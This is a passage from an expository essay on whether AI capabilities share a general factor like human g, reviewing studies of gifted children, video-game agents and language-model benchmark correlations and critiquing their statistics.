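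In the same sample, children with higher Vocabulary scores tended to have lower scores on Coding, a timed task of copying symbols. Selecting children by their total score can produce this pattern even if there is no trade-off between knowledge and speed. A child who is slow at Coding needs high scores elsewhere to reach the cut-off, while a fast child can reach it with a weaker vocabulary, and children who are weak at both are left out of the sample.

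Liratni and Pry also found that 87% of the children had a gap of more than 23 points between their best and worst parts, and that the average gap was 35.6 points. Some gap is expected in anyone with four scores. If the four parts correlate at about 0.5 in the general population, a reasonable assumption, the average child has a gap of about 22 points. High-IQ children would still be more uneven than that, but the 87% is less striking than it sounds because the 23-point threshold is close to the average child's gap.

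The other problem is that earlier samples came from clinics, as Hamdioui and Vaivre-Douret (2023) note in *The distribution of IQ index scores in the psychometric profile of children*. Families tend to visit a clinic because a child is struggling, and a very bright child with one weak ability may be more likely to struggle than one who is bright all round. Hamdioui and Vaivre-Douret instead tested 80 healthy pupils from Paris schools, 50 of whom had high IQs. The high-IQ group scored higher on every part of the test. Even the weaker abilities of such children are therefore strong compared with other children's, as the model predicts if all of the loadings are positive.

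### From people to AI systems

Publicity about AI systems has an effect similar to selecting people by their score on one test. Launch announcements lead with record results, and most people first hear of a system because of something it does extraordinarily well. Anyone who knows GPT-6 Astra for its results on research-level mathematics has in effect selected it for its strongest ability, and should expect it to be less impressive on other tasks.

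Developers can also pick the test after seeing the results, which exaggerates the effect. If a system takes ten tests, each with a g loading of 0.8, its best score will on average be about 0.9 standard deviations above the level its g predicts, just because it is the best of ten. A reader who sees only that score will overestimate the other nine.

Developers improve both the general and the specific parts of an AI system's abilities. Training a larger model on more data improves many abilities at once, which resembles moving up in g, probably with unequal loadings. Developers then train the model further on skills that are valuable or easy to check automatically, such as programming and mathematics, which adds to the specific parts. Both stages can widen the gaps in a profile, but a developer can also narrow them by training the system further on its worst ability. Neither calculation allows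 for this, because both describe choosing among existing people, which doesn't change what those people can do.

The findings about people are much harder to apply to AI than the arithmetic is. People share one basic brain design, and nearly all of them grow up with language, vision, a body and years of everyday experience. The positive manifold describes how people differ within that common design. Unlike anyone in a sample of gifted children, an AI system can lack a whole component, such as a memory that lasts from one session to the next. Without it, the system may fail tasks that every healthy adult can do, however good it is at everything else.

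This objection is weaker for large language models than for AI in general, because many of them have similar designs and learn from overlapping collections of text. The amount of computation used in training could even play a role like that of g, since it affects every ability a model has. Researchers can measure whether the models' scores rise and fall together, and the result could differ a lot between a group of similar language models and a group that also includes chess programs and self-driving cars.

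On a human scale, the average person has a flat profile by definition, and tilt is a departure from it. But AI systems can all share the same large gap between abilities, as the invented systems A, B and C did, and we can't use studies of gifted people to predict how big that shared gap will be.

The human data also cover a limited range. The one-in-10,000 scorers are about 3.7 standard deviations above the average, and nobody has a sample at 8. Even the units become doubtful at such high levels. On the scale that Morris and colleagues used for the AIME mathematics exam, a perfect score of 15 is only 2.5 standard deviations above the human average. A system could improve greatly beyond that point without raising its score, and its measured profile might look flatter as the scores for its weaker abilities approached the ceiling.

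The straight-line calculation applies to AI systems if we compare each one with other AI systems and use the correlation between abilities across those systems instead of the human one. The result depends heavily on that correlation. If two abilities correlate at 0.95, a system four standard deviations above the AI average on one will be, on average, only 0.2 standard deviations lower on the other. If they correlate at 0.3, the expected gap is 2.8 standard deviations.

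## Video-game programs and random agents: the first tests of Spearman's law in AI

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, published two studies of correlations across AI systems in 2019, one of which grew out of experiments from 2016. He wanted to know whether abilities are less correlated among more able programs, as Spearman's law would predict. These early studies tested weak systems, none of which was a language model. They are useful now mainly because they expose several problems that any later test of the law in AI has to solve.

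### Twenty-three programs and 245 game levels

The programs came from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition. As Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain in *General Video Game AI*, the organisers wanted to stop researchers from building tricks for particular games into their programs, so they didn't tell entrants which games the programs would play. The games were simple two-dimensional shooters, mazes and puzzles. Each program received a description of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to interpret the screen. It could also try out moves in a simulator, but had to choose each move within 40 milliseconds.

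Hernández-Orallo used the results of 23 programs on 49 games. Each game had five levels, and he treated each level as a separate task, giving 245 tasks in total. Each program attempted each level five times. Judging by their names, about half of the programs were textbook search methods or sample entries supplied with the competition software, including one that moved at random.

The average correlation between tasks was 0.106, and 58% of the correlations were positive. In Spearman's data, the average was 0.47 even for the more able children. A one-factor model explained 22% of the variation among the programs, so a program's success on one level was a weak predictor of its success on another.

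The correlation among tasks that separated the programs was probably higher. No program ever won some of the levels, and a correlation is undefined if every program has the same score. Hernández-Orallo therefore added a tiny random number to every result before rescaling each task to a standard deviation of 1. On a level that no program won, the rescaled scores are only random noise, so the level correlates at about zero with everything else.

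Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) studied the same programs in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* and kept only 154 levels, dropping the 91 on which every program had the same result. If those 91 levels were pure noise, the average correlation among the 154 would be about 0.27. This is an upper limit because they scored each level only as passed or failed, which makes identical results more common.

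### Why the spread of one program's scores is misleading

The better programs' scores varied more from task to task, but Hernández-Orallo warns against concluding from this that they were less general. Suppose one program scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 on four tasks and another scores 6, 6, 4 and 6. The second program's scores have four times the variance but exactly the same pattern.

When a program simply wins or loses each task, the variance contains no information beyond its success rate:

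variance = share of tasks won × share of tasks lost

A program that wins 10% of its tasks has a variance of 0.09. One that wins half has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible, whether it wins the easier half of every kind of game or wins every shooter and nothing else. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo make a similar point with calculators. We would call an ordinary pocket calculator general at multiplication even though it fails on very long numbers, but we wouldn't call a calculator general if it could multiply only even numbers.

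They therefore measured how much a program's results varied among tasks of similar difficulty. If a program wins everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it, its results don't vary within any one level of difficulty, so it counts as perfectly general. Across the 23 programs, ability had a correlation of −0.84 with regularity (the inverse of the ordinary variance), but −0.03 with generality, once they took difficulty into account. They found a similar contrast (−0.68 and −0.16) for about 40 learning methods that played Atari games.

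None of these measures shows how jagged the 23 programs were, because the competition data include no human scores.

### Comparing weaker and stronger programs

To test Spearman's law, Hernández-Orallo ranked the programs by average score and formed overlapping groups of 20 (programs 1 to 20, 2 to 21 and so on). He did the same with groups of 17, 14, 11, 8 and 5, and fitted a line through the average correlations for each group size. He concluded that the correlations did not clearly rise or fall with ability.

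By his own 95% intervals, two of the six lines slope slightly downward, as Spearman's law predicts. But those intervals are hard to trust because the groups overlap so much. Even the top and bottom groups share 17 of their 20 programs.

He also noticed that the correlations in a group closely followed the spread of overall performance in that group, and he connected this with Jensen's objection about range restriction. The match is mostly arithmetic. If scores on 245 tasks are all in standard deviations, then:

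variance of the programs' average scores = (1 + 244 × average correlation) ÷ 245

An average correlation of 0.106 gives a variance of 0.110, which is the figure he reports. Comparing the groups' average correlations is therefore almost the same as comparing their spread in overall performance. Sorting programs by overall performance and splitting the ranking into groups directly changes that spread, regardless of any change in the general factor.

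### Matching harder tasks to better programs

As with people, tasks that are too easy or too hard for a group hide the differences among its members. Hernández-Orallo therefore compared weaker groups on easier tasks and stronger groups on harder ones, much as Fogarty and Stankov had tried harder tasks with schoolboys. For the weakest 20 programs, for example, he used only the easiest 213 levels.

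He first measured difficulty by the official level numbers, and again found no clear trend. But the level number had a correlation of −0.03 with the programs' average success, so a game's fifth level was typically no harder than its first. The designers had varied the layout, the resources and the behaviour of other characters without making the levels steadily harder. He had no other ratings to use, so he inferred each task's difficulty from the results, as 1 minus the average success rate of all 23 programs.

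Two of the six lines now sloped clearly upward, the reverse of Spearman's law. The five best programs had an average correlation of about 0.13 on the 53 hardest levels, one of the highest for any group.

The problem with this analysis is that it calculates a program's ability, a task's difficulty and the correlations from the same results. A level may have a low success rate because it takes more skill or because it needs an unusual trick. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo found six levels on which weaker programs tended to do better than stronger ones. One of these, from a game called Factory Manager, ranked as the third hardest of all the levels.

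Levels that nobody won also count as the hardest, so their random scores mainly affect the stronger groups and pull the correlations in those groups towards zero. But the spread of overall performance increased with ability in all six analyses, which would push the correlations up. We can't separate these effects from a real change in the general factor.

Difficulty inferred in this way also depends on who is playing. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) later tested language models on games from the same collection. One of the 23 original programs, a sample entry that used the simulator to try out possible futures, won 28% of its games of Boulderdash and none of Escape. Gemini 3 Flash, a since-superseded Google language model, won 96% of its games of Escape and none of Boulderdash. It had the rules in words but no simulator.

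### Random agents and mirrored rewards

Hernández-Orallo's other study used tasks and agents that nobody had designed individually. Its world is a ring of 21 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, each of which is a task.

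An agent sits on one cell and sees the two cells beside it. It can move, and it can change the content of its cell. Its reward increases with the number of 1s around it, with nearby cells counting most. Some rules make high rewards easy to get by producing 1s, while others keep erasing them.

Hernández-Orallo generated 400 agents, each a random list of 1 to 20 simple instructions. Although the agents weren't designed to do anything useful, 91% of the correlations between tasks were positive, and the average correlation was 0.125. The correlations were lowest in the middle of the ability range. Many agents in that range probably had no effect on their surroundings, so their overall performance hardly differed.

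The positive correlations probably came from the reward, which was the same in every task. An agent that keeps writing 1s will do fairly well under many rules, and one that keeps writing 0s will do badly, though neither is adapting to the rule. Language models could show similar correlations if every benchmark gave higher marks to longer answers.

To remove this advantage, he mirrored the reward for half of the tasks, so that in those tasks the agent had to surround itself with 0s. He also let the agents detect whether their last reward was above a threshold, because otherwise every agent would have had the same average score. With these changes, the average correlation fell to 0.004 for 256 agents.

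That average doesn't by itself show that the general factor had disappeared. Suppose the habit of writing 1s still mattered as much as before, and any two ordinary tasks correlated at 0.125. Two mirrored tasks would also correlate at 0.125, because the same agents would do badly on both. An ordinary task and a mirrored one would correlate at −0.125. With 16,256 pairs of the same kind and 16,384 mixed pairs, the average would be almost zero even though one trait still affected every task.

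Factor analysis can detect such a trait because a negative loading explains as much variation as a positive one. A one-factor model explained 16% of the variation in the original version and 1% in the mirrored version, so the habit really had lost its influence.

This may be because of how Hernández-Orallo did the mirroring, which the paper describes inconsistently. According to the main text, he mirrored half of the tasks, but according to the captions, he mirrored half of the trials. If each task contained both mirrored and unmirrored trials, an agent that always wrote 1s would gain on some and lose on others, so it would finish close to the average on every task. That would fit the 1% better. The agents' new ability to detect rewards may also have contributed.

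In this artificial world, he could also use a better measure of difficulty, the length of the shortest program that does well enough on a task. The measure still depended partly on the sample, since he searched 400 random programs and set "well enough" at the score that the best 10% reached. When he matched harder tasks to more able agents, the correlations rose slightly with ability but stayed at roughly 0.01 or below.

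### The universal law of augmenting returns

These small upward slopes led Hernández-Orallo to propose a "universal law of augmenting returns", the opposite of Spearman's law. Under this law, more able populations of agents have a stronger positive manifold, provided that the tasks suit the agents' range of ability and their scores on the tasks differ. He offers this as a hypothesis for further experiments and says that his data don't clearly support it.

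His main argument is that artificial agents have no obvious point at which general ability would stop helping. Human tests run out of hard questions because people have to write them, but there is no limit to how difficult a task can be. This removes one reason to expect the correlations to fall as ability rises, but it isn't a reason to expect them to rise, since the general factor could stay equally important at every level.

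The design of the programs could raise the correlations. The program YOLOBOT won four of the eight single-player planning contests that Perez-Liebana and colleagues list for 2014 to 2018. It selects which of several specialised programs should play each game. If stronger entries contained more specialised programs and so covered more kinds of game, success on different games would be correlated, even if no single component was general. But if each team added different specialised programs, the correlations could fall.

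The condition that tasks be suitable is sensible, but it makes the law hard to refute. A researcher who found falling correlations could always blame the choice of tasks, unless she had set the difficulty ratings in advance, using something other than the agents' results.

The two studies are very weak evidence for either law. Spearman's law is about what happens when general ability is already high, and these agents had almost none. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that there was nothing yet to saturate. Even a real rise in correlation from zero to 0.01 would be little evidence about systems whose abilities correlate at 0.5 or more.

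Matching difficulty to ability has since become a practical way to test language models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of benchmark questions from the results of 102 models. Its method picks each new question to suit the model's performance so far, because a question is generally most informative when the model has about an even chance of answering it correctly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the method gave more stable and more valid results than a random selection of fifty times as many questions.

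Adaptive testing needs fewer questions to measure one model, but it doesn't solve the problem of inferred difficulty, since the ratings still come from other models' results. It also gives each model a different set of questions, which complicates direct comparison, as *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) points out. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use each question's content to rate its demands on 18 scales with written criteria, so the ratings stay the same when a new model arrives. Hernández-Orallo, one of the co-authors, had recommended this approach in 2019.

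## Language models from 2019 to 2026: is the general factor weakening?

Among the game-playing programs that Hernández-Orallo studied, success on one level only weakly predicted success on another. By contrast, a language model that beats another at mathematics will usually beat it at law and programming too, and a single factor seems to account for more of the differences among language models than g does among people.

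It is unclear whether the general factor is weakening. Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that it was strongest between March 2023 and March 2024 and has weakened since, as developers have built more specialised models. If that is right, a model's results on ordinary benchmarks are becoming a worse guide to its untested abilities.

### The general factor in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a positive manifold among models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The final version uses scores from March 2024. They started with 3,862 models, but many were slight variations on one another, which could have inflated the correlations, so they removed near-copies until 591 remained.

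The models had taken 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and everyday reasoning. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. Ilić and Gignac put the usual average for people at 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation among the models, compared with 40% to 50% in human samples.

Part of this gap comes from the tests. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, and the three knowledge tests were practically the same test, correlating at 0.98 or 0.99. None of the twelve measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac reply that even the verbal parts of the Wechsler tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. But the models' tests were also longer, with a median of 300 questions, and therefore more reliable. The six tests with about 50 questions or fewer had an average correlation of 0.63, close to that of the verbal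 Wechsler tests, so models may not differ much from people once the tests are similar in breadth and length.

Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower factors below the general one, as in some theories of human intelligence, but the data supported only one narrower factor, for knowledge and reading. They also found that larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, which had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters.

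They caution that the factor may reflect achievement, their term for a model doing well on many tests because its training covered similar material, rather than an ability to solve new kinds of problems. Correlations among familiar tests can't distinguish the two.

An earlier and much smaller study found a weaker pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes this 2023 study, in which Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation was 0.56, and they identified three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. However, comprehension correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two factors, so there could still have been a general factor above all three.

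### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor explains most of the differences between models, a single score for each model could capture most of those differences. The research group Epoch AI calculates such a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from 41 benchmarks. Its main advantage is that it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, such as an old model that would score zero on today's benchmarks and a new one that would get nearly everything right on the old ones.

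Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A computer estimates all of these numbers together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores:

predicted score = S(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. With a steeper slope, models go from failing the benchmark to solving it over a smaller range of capability.

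Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum. A specialised model can get a low score even if it is excellent in its own field.

The formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. Ho and colleagues say that this is false, and that they adopted it because it was the simplest thing to try. The formula still works fairly well. Its predictions accounted for 71% of the variation, on average, on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. The errors varied by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

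Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis with much the same result. The first component captured about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The second was only just larger than we would expect from random data. Long tasks that involve operating a computer had high weights on it, while video, visual puzzles and the hardest part of FrontierMath had negative weights. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness".

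The general factor also appears in correlations between pairs of benchmarks. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between two in different categories. A coding benchmark therefore predicts a model's mathematics scores nearly as well as another mathematics benchmark does.

### Why the estimates differ

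Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a considerably larger first component than Epoch AI did. Zhu used a snapshot from 6 July 2026 of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that gives every model the same tests under the same conditions. Across the 96 configurations (each is one model at one setting of reasoning effort) with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor accounting for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks from the same company.

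| Source | Models | Tests | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 open models | 12 | General factor: 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | Single factor: 75% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | First component: about 50% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | First component: 79% |
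| Krakauer | 19 models from major developers | 5 | First component: 90% |

Some of these numbers measure different things, since a first component usually captures more variation than a general factor does. If every pair of tests has the same correlation, then:

first component's share = (1 + (number of tests − 1) × correlation) ÷ number of tests

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.73, this gives 75%. With Zhu's method, Ilić and Gignac would therefore have got about 75% instead of 66%, so most of the apparent difference between the two studies comes from their methods.

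Epoch AI's 50% is harder to reconcile with the others. By the same formula, a 50% share across 20 or more benchmarks implies an average correlation of just under 0.5. But Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks that had enough models in common to compare.

Missing data may explain much of this. Most models have scores on only a few benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which leaves about four fifths of the grid empty. For the component analysis, Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of five similar models. If only a few models have scores on a benchmark, many of the others will get nearly the same estimate regardless of their ability, and the benchmark's correlations with other benchmarks will be too low. Filling gaps can also make correlations too high, because it makes similar models look even more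 alike. Zhu and Krakauer avoided the problem by using only models with complete scores, but that left Krakauer with very few models.

The correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are included. Epoch AI points out that one benchmark in its collection covers models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two models the same way, so a long time span produces high correlations. A benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024 could more easily rank them differently from other benchmarks.

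Zhu tried to measure this effect by estimating how much each benchmark's scores rise with release date, subtracting that trend and repeating the analysis on what was left. The first of three factors then accounted for 59.6% of the variation that the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%. (These figures cover only the shared variation, so they aren't comparable with the 79.4%.) The drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. Kearns had done something similar with model size on a different leaderboard and, according to Zhu, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

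Much of the general factor therefore seems to come from newer and larger models being better at everything. This part of the factor reflects a real difference in capability, but someone choosing between two models released in the same month should expect their strengths to differ more than they would predict from the headline figures.

A factor analysis also misses any ability that all the models share or all lack. The ADeLe Team, which developed the 18 rating scales described by Zhou and colleagues, makes this point in a criticism of factor studies and the Epoch index. The team also says it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that they are jagged. If the "capabilities" are factors, the two beliefs are consistent, since the invented systems A, B and C had a single factor and very uneven profiles.

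### What one number leaves out

Even a dominant factor can leave out useful information. Zhu tested this on four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as handling banking requests. For each one, Zhu hid the scores and predicted them from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%.

The improvement was small but statistically significant for the linear prediction methods, which worked best. The simple average did better than two methods based on decision trees. Its typical error was 0.47 standard deviations, which is less than half the error of guessing the same score for every model but large enough to matter if the hidden benchmark measures something dangerous.

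In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replaced the single capability score with four skills. The four-skill index predicted held-out scores much better than a one-number index did. However, only 6% of the pairs of test-takers and benchmarks had scores, and repeated runs produced different sets of skills until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The test-takers also included groups of people, whose pattern of strengths is very different from the models', so the result doesn't clearly show how many dimensions separate the models from one another.

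### Krakauer's four periods

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. To compare results over time, he ran a principal component analysis for each of four periods, using four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
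|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that in the second period, all the major developers were training larger models on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later, some trained models to reason at length before answering, while others concentrated on code or on tool use, such as web search. In the last period, a second component seems to separate models that are good at difficult reasoning from those that are good at recalling facts.

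This is a plausible story, and developers certainly did change their methods in 2024. The numbers are a poor test of it.

#### Too few models

With only three models, two components always describe the scores completely, so the first component can't account for less than 50%. If the four tests were unrelated, the first component would still capture about 72% on average with three models, and about 60% with four. Krakauer's figures for those periods are 79% and 64%. They are consistent with a strong general factor, a weak one or none, so there is almost no evidence for the initial rise or the last part of the fall. He acknowledges that four models are too few to test for a second factor.

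The drop from 92% to 80% between the two middle periods is more credible. Krakauer found a similar drop, from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period, when he added a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The general factor was clearly present in both periods. When he shuffled the scores on the four benchmarks to break any link between them, the first component exceeded 61% to 64% in only one shuffle in twenty.

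But the change from one period to the next could easily be due to chance. For any one pair of benchmarks, a fall in the correlation from 0.90 among eight models to 0.73 among seven gives a z-value of about 0.8, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging over the six pairs makes the estimate only somewhat more precise, because all six correlations come from the same 15 models.

Krakauer also reports a statistically significant turning point in early 2024 (p = 0.004), which he found by adding models in order of release and recalculating the first component each time. As he notes, consecutive values in such a series share all but one of their models, so the series would drift even if nothing had changed.

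#### Benchmarks that are too easy

By the later periods, the best models were close to the highest possible scores on several benchmarks. Krakauer estimates that scores on MMLU level off at about 94%. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% in the second period to 80% in the third. This ceiling effect would lower the correlations even if the general factor had not weakened.

In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), for example, the top five models scored within 1.3 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, while their GPQA Diamond scores spanned 9.1 points. A correlation calculated from those five models would be mostly noise. Across all 34 models in the study, the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.72.

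Developers also stop publishing results on old benchmarks once these become too easy. This helps explain why Krakauer had complete scores for only four models from the last period, even though it is the longest of the last three periods. Those four models may not be typical, since their developers still reported results on the old tests.

#### A narrower range of ability

The second period lasted 13 months and the third about six. The second included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, which was the weakest of the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks. A shorter period usually contains models with a narrower range of general ability, so range restriction could explain some of the fall.

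This effect could be large. In the second period, the average correlation of 0.90 means that g contributes about 0.90 of the variance of a typical test and the specific part contributes 0.10. If the specific variance stayed the same, the correlation would fall to 0.73 when g's contribution fell from 0.90 to 0.27, which would happen if the standard deviation of g among the models shrank by 45%. Krakauer argues that the fall can't come from general improvement over time because each period is so short, but this doesn't rule out a difference in spread between a period of 13 months and one of six. To rule that out, he would have to compare groups of models with a similar spread of ability, as Deary and colleagues did with schoolchildren.

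### Has the general factor collapsed?

Krakauer's own results include strong evidence against a collapse. When he pooled the 22 models with scores on all four benchmarks, the first component accounted for about 93% of the variation. Its share stayed above 90% at every step as he added newer models.

That figure overstates the general factor's strength because the pool combines very old models with very new ones, and a few recent models can't change it much. His more useful analysis removes the time trend. On the five benchmarks, this lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and every correlation remained positive. Steady improvement over time therefore doesn't fully explain the general factor.

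Krakauer notes that 77% is also the figure for the third period, and concludes that the field is now at that lower level. But the overall 77% comes from all 19 models, including those from the supposed peak, so it can't show whether or when a decline happened. With seven models in the third period, the match could also be a coincidence.

He sees further evidence of specialisation in the correlations that remain after he removes the first component. Seven of the ten are negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as a trade-off in which more of one ability means less of another. But the negative correlations are mostly a result of how the remaining scores are calculated. The first component gave the five benchmarks almost equal weights, so after its removal each model's scores must add up to nearly zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others.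 For five benchmarks with equal spread, the average correlation has to be −1 ÷ 4, or −0.25, even without real trade-offs.

MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. This suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate abilities, though 19 models is a small sample.

Krakauer considers his most important result the rotation of the general factor, meaning a change in how much each benchmark contributes to it. On the five benchmarks, adding one model, DeepSeek V3, moved the direction of the first component by 6.4 degrees. A rotation that small barely changes the weights (the cosine is 0.994). Removing DeepSeek V3 from the complete sample moves the direction by 5.6 degrees, so the rotation comes largely from one unusual model.

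The larger studies show no decline. The first component's share was about 75% in Ilić and Gignac's data from March 2024, by the formula above, and 79% in Zhu's data from July 2026. Zhu's tests were also more varied, since they included research-level physics and long tasks with tools. The comparison is rough because the earlier sample consisted largely of small open models and the later one came from a commercial leaderboard. That difference could hide a moderate decline among similar models. But if the general factor had mostly disappeared in late 2024, Zhu's 12 benchmarks should not correlate at 0.79 on average nearly two years later.

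The general factor among language models is therefore still strong, and nobody has good evidence that it is weakening. A proper test would follow comparable groups of models for several years and replace each benchmark before it became too easy.

### One deep ability or many separate investments

A strong general factor could have very different causes. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, many unrelated abilities each need their own work. Scores still rise together, because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of them at once.

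Both worlds produce a large first component, and the real world is probably a mixture of the two. Epoch AI notes that AI history has examples of each. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, could only play Go. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary text, but they outperformed many programs that researchers had built for particular language tasks.

Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic has concentrated on coding and on long tasks with tools, and its models became very good at those without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. This would be hard to explain if there were only one ability to improve. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to spend this way if general improvement were enough, although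 that training could also help with other tasks.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It analyses over 4,000 open models on six benchmarks, estimating a general factor and a specific factor for each benchmark. Models with ten times as many parameters were about one unit higher on the general factor, and this relation was very stable across different samples of questions. Larger models were no better on the specific factor for following instructions once the general factor was taken into account.

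Further training had a different effect. Instruction-tuned models were 1.82 units higher on the specific factor for following instructions. They were also 1.03 units lower on the specific factor for MuSR, a test of informal reasoning about stories, though that estimate was less reliable. So size behaves like the single cause in the deep world, while later training behaves more like the separate causes in the contingent one. We would expect this pattern in a mixture of the two worlds, but the evidence is not experimental, because the people who tuned the models also chose which ones to tune.

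#### What each explanation predicts above human level

If the deep explanation is right, a model should improve even at skills nobody trained it in as it becomes far better than people at mathematics. Correlations between abilities should remain high as models pass human level, if the tests are hard enough. A model's scores could still be uneven, because some tests reflect the underlying ability more than others, but the weak spots should shrink as that ability grows. An evaluator could get a useful warning of a dangerous skill from a model's general score, even if the model's developer had never worked on that skill.

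In the contingent world, the outcome depends on what developers pay for. Epoch AI expects models to keep improving at most things as long as funding continues, but says developers would have to pay for each improvement on each benchmark. Some skills would probably be much cheaper to push beyond human level than others. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it takes years to find out whether a political strategy worked. Models could then become vastly superhuman at tasks a computer can check and remain near human level at tasks whose results take years to appear.

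Correlations across models wouldn't necessarily reveal growing jaggedness. If every developer focused on the same easily improved skills, in roughly the same proportions, models would become more jagged while a single factor still explained the differences between them. The correlations would fall only if developers made different choices, for example if one concentrated on biology and another on software. So even if Krakauer's decline were real, it would show only that developers' priorities had diverged.

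#### How to tell them apart

Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores still rise with general capability on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained for. The scores should rise with general capability in the deep world and have little or no relation to it in the contingent world.

Outsiders can't be sure that a task is unusual for a model, because they don't know what it saw in training. Epoch AI also suspects a selection effect, in which benchmarks where the best models do badly attract more attention than those where they do as well as expected. If so, anyone who picked from the famous benchmarks would find too many exceptions to the general factor.

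A possible candidate appeared in July 2026, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, and reported that they struggle to do so. Low scores alone don't favour the contingent explanation, since a very hard test would produce them whichever explanation is true. The correlation between EBR-bench scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index would be informative, but measuring it requires some models to do clearly better than others.

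An experiment inside an AI company would give a clearer answer. The developer could take two copies of a model, train one further on a single skill such as programming, and test both on skills that were absent from the extra training. If the trained copy improved broadly, that would support the deep explanation. If it improved only at programming and closely related tasks, that would favor the contingent one. The developer would have to choose the other tests before seeing any results. It would also have to repeat the experiment with several skills, because programming might transfer unusually well.

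## Models and people on the same scales

Correlations among language models can't show whether a model becomes more or less uneven as it surpasses people. For that, researchers need human scores on the same tests and a way to combine them with the models' scores. Morris and colleagues summarize a model's profile in a single jaggedness index. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab instead fits models and groups of people together on four scales of skill. Both methods make sense around human level but have problems above it.

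### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues start with a model's rescaled scores, in human standard deviations above or below the human average. They then clip the extremes. With a limit of 3, any score above +3 counts as +3 and any score below −3 counts as −3. The index is the standard deviation of one model's clipped scores:

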